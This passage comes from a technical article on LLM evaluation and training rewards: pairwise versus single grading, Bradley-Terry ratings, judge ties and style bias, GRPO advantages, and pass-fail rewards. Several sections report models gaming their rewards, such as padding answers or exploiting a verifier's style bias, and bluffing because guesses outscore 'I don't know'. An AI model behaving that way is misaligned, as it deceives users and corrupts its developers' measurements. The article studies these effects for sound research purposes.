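Suppose that each model's scores vary from prompt to prompt with a variance of 1, and that the two models' scores on the same prompt have a correlation of ρ. The difference between the two scores then has a variance of

1 + 1 − 2ρ = 2(1 − ρ).

If ρ is 0.8, the variance of the differences is 0.4. An evaluator who subtracts continuous scores prompt by prompt gets 1/0.4, or 2.5, units of Fisher information per prompt about the difference between the models' means. An evaluator who records only the winner keeps the share R(u), where u is now the size of the mean difference in standard deviations of the differences. For closely matched models, that share is 64 percent, or about 1.6 units. An evaluator who analyzes the continuous scores as two unrelated samples gets only 0.5 units per prompt, because the variance is then 2.

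The table gives the information per prompt for other correlations, and adds the case of two pass-fail grades with the cut-off at the mean.

| What the evaluator uses | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous scores, subtracted prompt by prompt | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| Pairwise verdict | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.59 | 3.18 |
| Two pass-fail grades, subtracted prompt by prompt | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
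| Continuous scores, treated as unrelated samples | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a correlation of 0.8, an evaluator who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations needs about 78 prompts with continuous scores, 125 with pairwise verdicts and 250 with pass-fail grades. Treating the continuous scores as unrelated samples raises their requirement from 78 to 392. A comparison therefore carries about twice as much information as two pass-fail grades, but only if the outputs share a prompt that affects both, and it carries no more than the two grades when the outputs have nothing in common, as in the first column.

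The advantage also shrinks as the gap in quality between the models grows. If one model is better by one standard deviation, it wins 94 percent of the comparisons, and each verdict retains 24 percent of the information in the continuous scores.

These figures assume that the differences follow a bell curve with a known spread and, most importantly, that comparing adds no noise. If the grader's sense of the difference contains an error with variance v, the information in a verdict falls to 0.64/(0.4 + v). Once v reaches about 0.42, slightly more than the variance of the true differences, the verdict is no more informative than two error-free pass-fail grades. Continuous scores are also sensitive to error. If each score contains an independent error with a variance of 0.11, the two scores are only as informative as one error-free comparison, even though repeated scores of the same output would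 still have a correlation of 0.90. Choosing between the formats therefore requires knowing how much error each one adds.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To rank more than two models, evaluators usually combine the verdicts with a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a strength θ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

If A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 73 percent of the time, A is one unit stronger than B and two units stronger than C, so A should beat C 88 percent of the time. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded verdicts. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve to relate differences in strength to win rates, but with different units, and update the strengths after each match.

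This formula also gives the probability of answering a test question correctly, with the question's difficulty in place of the opponent's strength. The information in a verdict is P(1 − P), which is highest when P is 1/2, so comparisons between evenly matched opponents are the most informative, as are tasks with an even chance of success.

The formula uses only the differences between strengths. Adding 10 to every θ changes none of the probabilities, so the verdicts can't show whether any competitor is good enough to use. A win rate also doesn't show how large the differences are. A model that gives slightly better answers on 60 percent of prompts and harmful ones on the rest can win 60 percent of its comparisons.

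The model also assumes that quality falls on a single scale, which rules out a stable cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found inconsistent preferences of this kind in 7.6 percent of samples with a large Llama 3 judge and 10.8 percent with a small one.

### Where people compare better than they score

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that scores are sure to be at least as good as comparisons only if people make the same errors when they compare as when they score. Under that assumption, a comparison can be calculated from two scores by checking which is higher, and the data processing inequality holds that no calculation can add information to the data it starts from.

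Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested this assumption in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 people. Some, chosen at random, answered with numbers, such as the distance between two cities. The others saw the same questions in pairs and picked the one with the larger answer. Shah and colleagues then turned the numbers into comparisons, counting ties as half an error, and checked how often each method put a pair in the wrong order.

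| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
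| Judging the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating the relevance of images | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

The taglines and image ratings have no right answers, so their "errors" are disagreements between people. Comparing did better on all seven tasks, by 2 to 29 percentage points, and took less time. Part of the time saved is probably because comparing needs only one answer for two questions.

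Fewer errors per answer may not make comparisons more accurate overall, since each one supplies only a yes or a no. For three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues therefore estimated the whole list of true values from either five people's scores or five people's comparisons. The average squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores for city distances, 0.444 and 0.508 for piano notes, and 0.358 and 0.350 for spelling mistakes. The two methods were about equal on the spelling task, where comparing had reduced the errors per answer only slightly. The researchers also rescaled both sets of estimates to the range of the true values, which gave the comparisons some help because they can't supply a range themselves.

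Shah and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the error of both methods shrinks in proportion to the number of answers, so collecting more answers doesn't change which method is better. The proof gives little guidance on how low the noise in comparisons has to be for comparisons to be the better method, because its upper and lower bounds on the error differ by a factor of at least 400,000. They advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise.

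### Ties that a comparison can break

Pairwise comparison may have a further advantage for LLM judges, because their scores often tie. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) examines this problem in best-of-n selection, where a system generates several answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values, and about 67 percent of the pairs of answers to the same prompt received equal scores. Selecting by score produced 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have produced.

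The scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores over all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, so a standard check of the overall correlation would have missed the problem. Much of the overall agreement came from recognizing prompts whose four answers were all good or all poor, which doesn't help anyone choose among the four.

Landesberg then showed the same judge 7,000 pairs of answers and asked which was better. Ties fell from 60 to 4 percent of pairs, and the share of the possible improvement rose from 21 to 61 percent. In 3,662 of the pairs, the single scores had tied although the reference scores differed. The judge picked the better answer in 78.5 percent of these, where a coin flip would have been right half the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66 percent when the two answers were close to 94 percent when they were far apart. So the judge could detect many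 differences that its scores left out. (The reference scores are themselves only a proxy for quality, as Landesberg notes.)

Comparison did worse than single scores in a stricter test, where the judge compared all six pairs among four answers and Landesberg checked how good the overall winner was. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, comparisons achieved 12 percent of the possible improvement on 100 prompts and single scores achieved 26 percent. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, the figures were 69 and 80 percent. Comparing also used about twice as many tokens. These samples are small and may be unusual, since GPT-5's single scores had achieved only 21 percent in the main experiment. Still, they show that breaking ties doesn't guarantee a better choice.

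### Style can decide a close comparison

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether irrelevant features of an answer can change a judge's preference. They recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, then had the losing answer rewritten to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to keep its facts unchanged. Averaged over four judges from the Llama and Qwen families, preferences switched to the rewritten answer in about 35 percent of pairwise comparisons, compared with 9 percent when preferences were inferred from single scores on a seven-point scale.

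The cut-off at zero that makes comparison efficient also lets a small but consistent bias produce a large win rate when the models' answers differ little in quality. Suppose that two models' answers are equally good on average and that the quality differences between them have a standard deviation of only 0.1. If a confident tone adds 0.1 to the judge's impression of one model's answers, that model will win 84 percent of the comparisons. The same tone would raise its average score by only 0.1, and a reader would see that the gap is small.

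Coarse grades may be less affected by such a bias simply because they are too coarse to reflect it. Tripathi and colleagues also gave the judges pairs of answers that followed all the formatting instructions in a prompt equally well. The single scores tied on 85 to 93 percent of these pairs. In pairwise comparison, the judges could declare a tie but did so on only 2 to 7 percent.

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, show how equal scores can hide a bias. They played AI judges of speech quality the same recording at two volumes, 6 decibels apart. All five judges that could make comparisons favored the louder version. But one of them, SQ-LLM, gave both versions the same score when it scored them separately. Its scale was too coarse to show the preference, but the same bias could push a recording near a cut-off into the next grade.

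Coarseness can't fully explain what Tripathi and colleagues found, though. In another test, one answer followed all three instructions and the other broke one, two or three of them. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of pairwise judgments, especially when it broke only one or two instructions, but barely changed the accuracy of single scores. Single scores could still reflect the broken instructions and were little affected by tone, perhaps because a judge that sees one answer at a time relies more on the instructions and less on contrasts in style.

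This matters for public rankings because developers can influence their models' style. Tripathi and colleagues made the three lowest-ranked models' answers more assertive, and those models rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons but less in one based on single scores. Single grades look safer when an evaluator can state the requirements exactly, as with formatting instructions. But all four judges are older open models, and the rates for current ones may be quite different.

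### Unstable verdicts on nearly equal answers

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how often a judge contradicts itself. For each of 29 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared the same two answers 50 times and scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4.

On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same pair. This rate was above 20 percent for 28 percent of the tasks and reached 56 percent for one. A rate above 50 percent is possible because a tie counts as a third outcome. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other, and neither judge scored one set of answers significantly higher overall. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices can create an impression of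 certainty about differences that may not exist.

That is a good reason not to trust a single verdict on a close pair, but it doesn't make single scores the better choice. Scores for the same answer also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If two answers differ by 0.36 points on average, scoring each one once will put them in the wrong order about a third of the time, ignoring ties. The pairwise verdicts were considerably more stable than that. But stability is weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly stable as long as the order stays the same. GPT-4o-mini's most common verdict favored the first-listed answer on 72 percent of tasks.

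On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95 percent probability of matching the verdict of all 50 runs. Someone who must choose between two particular answers may need that many. An evaluator who wants to know how close the answers are should record the share of runs each answer wins, as with repeated pass-fail grades. In a comparison of two models over hundreds of prompts, random flips in opposite directions largely cancel. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the average flip rate to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini, so some of the instability comes from something other than temperature.

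The exact rates may not carry over to other evaluations, because they come from 29 tasks and two small judges from one company. The general pattern should carry over, because even a small error can change the winner when the difference is near zero.

### Comparing papers that share no prompt

Comparisons can also look better than single grades because of where the evaluator puts the cut-off. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) used language models to assess papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. GPT-4o-mini read the titles and abstracts of 232 papers. In one condition it rated each paper from 1 to 10. In another it compared papers in pairs, with about ten comparisons per paper, and the researchers calculated Elo ratings from the results.

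Both methods ordered the papers about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.41 with the human reviewers' average scores. But when Huang and Zhou rejected every paper that scored below 6, they caught only 4.3 percent of the papers that the reviewers had scored below 6 using the single ratings, compared with 66.4 percent using the Elo ratings. 97 percent of the single ratings were between 6 and 8, so few papers fell below the cutoff. The Elo ratings covered more of the scale, partly because the researchers had stretched them to run from 1 to 10.

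Huang and Zhou then repeated the analysis on all 11,513 scored submissions and moved each method's cut-off so that it rejected 59.5 percent of the papers, the same share that the reviewers had scored below 6. The kappa for agreement with the reviewers' decisions rose from 0.004 to 0.112 for single ratings. It was 0.079 for Elo ratings, so pairwise comparison no longer had an advantage, and it had taken about four times as many calls to the model. In practice, an evaluator would have to estimate the share to reject because the reviewers' scores wouldn't be available yet.

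Neither method is good enough to decide which papers to accept. Even after the adjustment, both were less accurate than rejecting every paper, which would be correct 59.5 percent of the time. A single human reviewer agreed with the average of the other reviewers at a kappa of 0.341.

The result is also weaker evidence about model evaluation than it seems, because two papers on different subjects have no prompt in common. That corresponds to a correlation of zero in the first table, at which a comparison has no advantage over pass-fail grades and carries less information than continuous scores. Two answers to the same medical question are a more favorable case for comparison.

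### Averaging over the probabilities of the grades

A judge may be able to produce a fine score from a coarse scale without comparing anything. Before a language model writes a grade, it assigns a probability to each grade it could write. The usual practice is to keep only the most likely one. An evaluator who has access to the probabilities can calculate an average instead:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + K × P(K).

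Suppose a judge assigns a 55 percent probability to a grade of 4 for each of two answers. For the first answer, it assigns 40 percent to a 5 and 5 percent to a 3. For the second, it assigns 5 percent to a 5 and 40 percent to a 3. If the evaluator keeps only the most likely grade, both answers get a 4, but their probability-weighted averages are 4.35 and 3.65.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean of a judge's distribution over grades with its most likely grade. They tested four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench, two collections of answer pairs in which people have marked the better answer. Using the mean identified the better answer more often in 92 of 120 cases, though the cases reuse the same judges and questions and so aren't independent. When GPT-4o graded single answers from 1 to 9 without first explaining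 its reasoning, using the mean instead of the most likely grade raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0 to 88.0 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 72.2 to 79.3 percent.

Nearly all of this gain came from ties. With GPT-4o, the most likely grades tied on 17 percent of the pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. The means were right on 72 percent of those tied pairs, which adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 percentage points of the 4-point gain. The same calculation accounts for 6.7 of Llama's 7.1 points.

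Offering the judge more grades was much less useful. With 99 grades instead of 9, GPT-4o's most likely grades tied slightly more often, on 20 percent of pairs. The probabilities GPT-4o assigned to the grades held finer detail, but it did not use the extra grades to separate similar answers, just as the judges that scored from 0 to 1 kept returning to a few round numbers.

Averaging also narrows the gap between single grading and pairwise comparison. When Wang and colleagues used only the most likely output, GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench was 84.0 percent with single grades and 89.7 percent with comparisons. With averages, it was 88.0 and 90.5 percent. Keeping more detail from the single grades thus removed more than half of the apparent advantage of comparing. The smaller judges often did better with single grades than with comparisons, perhaps because judging two answers at once requires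 a stronger model.

Written reasoning reduces the benefit of averaging, because a judge that has reasoned to a 7 puts nearly all its probability on 7. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities was 0.10 without written reasoning and 0.04 with it, with the full range of grades scaled to 1. When the researchers averaged the judges' scores, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. This result isn't a general rule, because some of the small judges became much worse at direct comparisons without reasoning, and all four models are well behind current ones.

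When a provider doesn't release the probabilities, an evaluator can approximate the average by running the judge several times at a temperature above zero. In Landesberg's experiment on 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99 to 29 percent. The judge's accuracy at finding the best answer rose only from 48.4 to 51.4 percent, so averaging broke many ties without identifying the best answer.

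### Putting comparisons on a common scale

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) describes a method from the company Cohere meant to keep the fine distinctions of comparison while also showing whether an output is any good. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues developed it for search engines, where the prompts are search queries and the outputs are documents. An LLM judge repeatedly scores groups of ten documents for the same query relative to one another, and a Bradley-Terry model turns these judgments into a strength t for each document. The strengths rank the documents for one query but can't be compared between queries, because the best document for one query may be excellent and the best for another useless.

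The judge therefore also checks every document against five yes-or-no criteria of increasing strictness, from "is the topic related to the query?" to "does it treat the topic in depth?" Item response theory connects the two sets of judgments, with documents in the place of models and criteria in the place of tasks. A document's chance of meeting a criterion then depends on the document's ability θ, the criterion's difficulty b and the value a, which measures how sharply the criterion separates better documents from worse ones. Each criterion has the same a and b for every query, which is what makes the scale a common one. Schmidt and colleagues then assume that

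θ = τt + α,

and choose τ and α separately for each query to fit the yes-or-no results. If most of a query's documents fail even the easy criteria, α moves all of them down. τ allows for the judge being more decisive on some queries than on others.

For example, the best documents for two queries might have the same strength t but end up at −1.5 and 1.5 on the common scale. The criterion "does it directly answer the question?" has a difficulty of 0.71 and an a value of 1.16 on one group of datasets, so the first document would meet it 7 percent of the time and the second 71 percent. Because τ is always positive, the adjustment never changes the order of the documents within a query.

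Forty-six people graded 2,268 documents without seeing the judge's scores. The adjustment raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. Given one document that people found useful and one they did not, the adjusted scores ranked the useful one higher 91.0 percent of the time. The figure for the benchmarks' existing labels, most of them binary, was 65.1 percent, counting ties as half. It was lower because the labels were the same for about half of these pairs.

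The researchers also used the scores to compare rerankers, programs that sort search results. In 185 contests between two rerankers, only one of the two scoring methods matched the human graders' choice. The new method was the one that matched in 72.4 percent of these contests. Chance would give about 53 percent, because the old method tied more often. People agreed with the new scores 96.8 percent of the time when one reranker led by at least 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, but about half the time when the lead was below 0.02.

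On one group of 13 datasets, the share of reranker pairs with a statistically significant difference rose from 34.1 to 63.5 percent. Most of that increase came from the yes-or-no criteria, since counting how many each document met separated about as many pairs on its own. The comparisons helped order similar documents for the same query. Three other LLM judges, shown the ten best documents by each method, preferred the list that used comparisons in 81 to 99 percent of the queries on which they had a preference. An evaluator who only wants to know which of two systems is better on average may therefore get most of the benefit from several well-spaced criteria. Adding comparisons may help when the task is to choose among similar outputs.

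The common scale depends on how accurately the judge answers the criteria. If the judge is too lenient about what counts as a direct answer, every document will look better than it is. The human graders answered questions designed to resemble the criteria, which probably raised the agreement. Both the graders and the judge assessed whether a document seemed relevant, but did not check whether it was true. Cohere paid for the study and sells two of the 14 rerankers in it. Schmidt and colleagues suggest using the method for chatbot answers, with separate scales for qualities such as correctness and safety, but they tested it only on search results.

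## Coarse grades used as training rewards

Developers also use grades to train models. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, a grader turns the answer into a number called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. Training doesn't use any information about the answer that the grader leaves out of the reward.

A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, often 8 or 16, and the software compares their rewards. If rᵢ is the reward of answer i, its advantage is

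Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. The software makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose that 2 of 8 answers pass and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each fail has one of −0.58.

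For pass-fail rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how strongly one prompt changes the model. If k of G answers pass, the change points away from the fails and toward the passes, and its size is proportional to

√(k(G − k)) / G.

This is 0.5 when half the answers pass, 0.33 when one in eight passes, and zero when all of them pass or none do.

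### Groups with identical grades

If every answer in a group gets the same grade, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The formula for the advantage is then undefined, and standard software sets all the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. The model learns nothing from the comparison, even if some of the answers were much better than others. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. If each answer passes with probability p, independently of the others, a group is silent with probability

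p^G + (1 − p)^G.

A developer can instead keep generating answers until the group contains both a pass and a fail. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of answers this takes as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the probability that an answer passes.

| Pass rate | Silent groups of 8 | Silent groups of 16 | Answers needed for a pass and a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | 3 |
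| 80% | 17% | 3% | 5 |
| 90% | 43% | 19% | 10 |
| 98% | 85% | 72% | 50 |
| 99% | 92% | 85% | 100 |

Groups of answers also provide no training signal when the pass rate is so low that every answer fails. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a small model that solved only 0.08 percent of arithmetic problems with one prompt, so 99.4 percent of its groups of 8 would contain no correct answer. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems of varying difficulty, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups with no training signal at 44 percent for groups of 8.

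As in evaluation, a third grade helps only if it divides the category that most answers fall into. Suppose 98 percent of answers pass and each group contains sixteen answers. If the grader splits the passes evenly into adequate and excellent, all sixteen answers get the same grade in about 2 of every 100,000 groups. If the grader instead splits the fails into mild and severe, all sixteen still get the same grade in 72 percent of groups, and those groups provide no training signal.

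Finer rewards have a disadvantage in GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences count as much as large ones. Two answers with rewards of 0.90 and 0.91 have advantages of −1 and 1, the same as if the rewards had been 0 and 1. If the answers are equally good and the gap comes from the judge's random error, training favors one of them at random and at full strength, whereas a pass-fail grade would usually have favored neither. Random errors tend to cancel over many prompts, but a judge's consistent preference for long answers does not. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which shrinks these two advantages to −0.005 and 0.005.

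Another way to handle silent groups is to discard them and sample more prompts until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that this raised a model's score on AIME 2024, a high school mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. The developers added several changes one at a time, with this one last, so the gain may depend on the earlier ones. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that discarding silent groups used more computation and hindered further improvement once accuracy had peaked. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) offers a possible reason for the hindered improvement. On prompts that the model usually fails, discarding silent groups strengthens the push away from wrong answers more than the push toward right ones.

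Discarding also can't help when hardly any group contains a pass. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested a reward given only to answers that passed a strict rubric. Of 6,000 answers in groups of six, 21 earned it, so at most 21 of the 1,000 groups provided any training signal. Answers with rubric scores of 0.92, 0.89 and 0.88 got the same zero as the worst ones. Two graded rewards based on the rubric were above zero for 62 percent of answers.

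### Changes that a single cut-off hides

Even when groups are not silent, pass-fail rewards can hide a change in the model. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, starts from the usual assumption that each criterion has an underlying score S and a fixed cut-off c. A stretch multiplies every score's distance from the cut-off by the same positive number d:

S′ = c + d(S − c).

Scores above the cut-off stay above it and scores below stay below, so no verdict changes.

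Suppose the scores on one criterion follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and an answer passes if it scores above 60. Stretching the scores around 60 by a factor of 1.5 moves a score of 50 to 45 and a score of 80 to 90. The new curve has a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 15. The table shows the effect of adding a second cut-off at 50 to distinguish answers that partly meet the criterion.

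| Grade | Before the stretch | After the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Fully met (above 60) | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Partly met (50 to 60) | 13.6% | 11.1% |
| Not met (below 50) | 2.3% | 4.8% |

The pass rate is the same, but the share of answers that don't meet the criterion at all has doubled. An analyst who knows the cut-offs can also calculate the new standard deviation from the three shares, as in the earlier comparison of a steady and an erratic model.

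A single cut-off can't separate the mean of the scores from their spread, and Cole's theorem extends this familiar limit to several criteria at once. If the scores follow a joint bell curve and every criterion is pass-fail, two sets of scores produce the same pass rates, including how often any two criteria pass together, exactly when one set is a stretched version of the other. Each criterion's scores are stretched around its cut-off by a factor d, which can differ between criteria. A criterion with three or more grades and fixed cut-offs must have d = 1, but pass-fail criteria can still be stretched without detection.

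A stretch matters because it makes the failures worse. In the example, the share of answers below 40 rises from 0.1 to 1.0 percent. However, the stretch leaves every pass-fail reward unchanged, so the rewards neither encourage nor prevent it. It would have to arise as a side effect of something else.

Cole used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, with 16 answers per prompt. The prompts came from MATH, which contains competition problems, and SciBench, which contains college science problems. A 27-billion-parameter judge graded every answer on seven criteria, marking each as fully met, partly met or not met. Cole estimated the cut-offs and the correlations between criteria from 8,192 early answers on each dataset. Cole then stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, for 14 stretches in all.

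With two grades, all 14 stretches were undetectable, as the theorem requires. With three grades, each stretch moved between 2 and 12 percent of the probability from some combinations of grades to others. A test on 1,024 answers, the number in one training step, had at least 96.5 percent power to detect each stretch at the 5 percent significance level.

That power is an upper limit, because the test used the exact distributions of grades before and after the stretch, which someone monitoring a real training run would have to estimate. The test also requires the cut-offs to stay fixed, but on both datasets they drifted by more than sampling error could explain. Cole constructed the stretches, and four searches through answers from training found no harmful change that was exactly invisible. The experiment therefore shows that three grades would reveal a stretch, but it is not evidence that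 stretches are common.

To tell unusual changes from ordinary improvement, Cole assumes that ordinary improvement raises a single shared quality, and that the grade on each criterion rises according to its sensitivity to that quality. On MATH and SciBench, this assumption roughly fit the changes during training. On HealthBench, with four criteria, it predicted the grades worse than assuming no change, perhaps because medical answers improve on one criterion at a time.

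Some changes cannot be detected however fine the grades are. If a model learns a confident style that raises the judge's scores on every criterion in the same proportions as real improvement would, the underlying scores are the same in both cases. Cole constructed two models whose predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points, although each of the 2,187 possible combinations of grades was equally frequent in both. Only outside evidence, such as known correct answers or an independent judge, can tell such models apart.

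### The incentive to guess

Pass-fail grading can also encourage a model to bluff. The language model DeepSeek-V3, asked for the researcher Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such behavior persists partly because most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess that is right with probability q earns q points on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0, so guessing is the better strategy whenever q is above zero.

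They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the prompt and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 0 points for "I don't know". The expected score of an answer is then

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if q is greater than t. The table gives the expected score for three penalties. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 as the penalty for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

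| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 8 right. With one point per correct answer and no penalty, the guessing model scores 68 and the abstaining model scores 60. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the guessing model's score falls to 36, while the abstaining model's stays at 60.

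In GRPO, a single lucky guess is enough to discourage a model from admitting that it doesn't know. If the model says "I don't know" seven times in a group of eight and guesses correctly once, the guess gets an advantage of 2.65 and each admission gets −0.38.

The argument describes the best strategy for a given scoring rule, but Kalai and colleagues didn't train any models to measure how much of the problem the rule causes. They say many false statements originate earlier, when a model learns to predict text. The penalty isn't right for every use. A programmer who can test a suggested fix in seconds loses little from a wrong guess and may prefer a model that always tries.

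More grades alone would not solve the problem, because a grader could still put "I don't know" in the same category as a wrong answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

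A pass-fail reward can distinguish wrong answers from admissions of ignorance. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gave a reward of 0 to any answer that contradicted documents retrieved from the web and 1 to everything else, including "I don't know". On two sets of short questions, the share of wrong answers from Qwen3-8B fell from 60.6 to 27.6 percent. On one of them, PopQA, the trained model declined to answer 55 percent of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22 to 40 percent. When required to guess, it was about as accurate as before training, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

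### Experiments with binary and graded rewards

Chen and colleagues also compared their pass-fail reward with two finer ones. The first, VeriScore, breaks an answer into separate claims and rewards the share that the retrieved documents support. The second is an LLM judge's 0-to-10 rating of general quality. The last column shows how the model did on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares its answers with another model's.

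| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Pass-fail | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| General quality, 0 to 10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |

The pass-fail reward reduced errors most and hardly affected general quality. With VeriScore, a model could raise its reward by adding true but irrelevant statements or by staying vague, and its answers became less useful. The two rewards differ in both what they measure and how finely they measure it, but two further tests help separate these explanations. When the same verifier rated factual accuracy from 0 to 10, the model exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. When the researchers converted VeriScore to pass-fail with a cutoff of 0.5, quality still suffered. A pass-fail scale was therefore not enough on its own,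 and Chen and colleagues credit the combination of a binary reward with a judgment of the whole answer.

Their reward can also be exploited, because an answer with almost no claims contains no errors. GRPO training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. When the researchers made this penalty too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers.

Training with rubrics usually rewards an answer either only if it meets every criterion or in proportion to the share of criteria it meets. He, Li and colleagues (2025) tried both in *AdvancedIF*, training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on prompts with many instructions. Before training, the model followed all the instructions on 51.4 percent of test prompts. This rose to 58.1 percent with the all-or-nothing reward and 53.6 percent with the fractional reward. The paper reports an average of 55.7 percent for a mixture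 of the two, but the mixture's scores on the three kinds of prompts average 52.8 percent, which is no better than the fractional reward.

The all-or-nothing reward had an advantage because the test also counts only answers that meet every criterion. The fractional reward still led, 64.4 to 56.4 percent, on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, but it left the model worse at complex single requests than before training. The model's starting point probably matters too. An all-or-nothing reward works best when about half the answers earn it, as on this test. The heart-disease model learned almost nothing from one because only 0.35 percent of answers earned it.

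A fractional reward can also produce more answers that meet every criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a model on some of the AdvancedIF prompts, rewarding each answer by the share of criteria it met. The number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, and answers became a third shorter. They didn't test an all-or-nothing reward, and they used the same 81 prompts to choose which version of the model to keep.

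The main weakness of adding up criteria is that a model can meet the easy ones and neglect the one that matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes a compromise that groups related criteria and awards a group's points only if an answer meets all of them. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, instead estimate an answer's quality from which criteria it meets, so that two answers with equal totals can earn different rewards. Their method scored 1.7 points higher on average than ordinary GRPO across four sets of questions.

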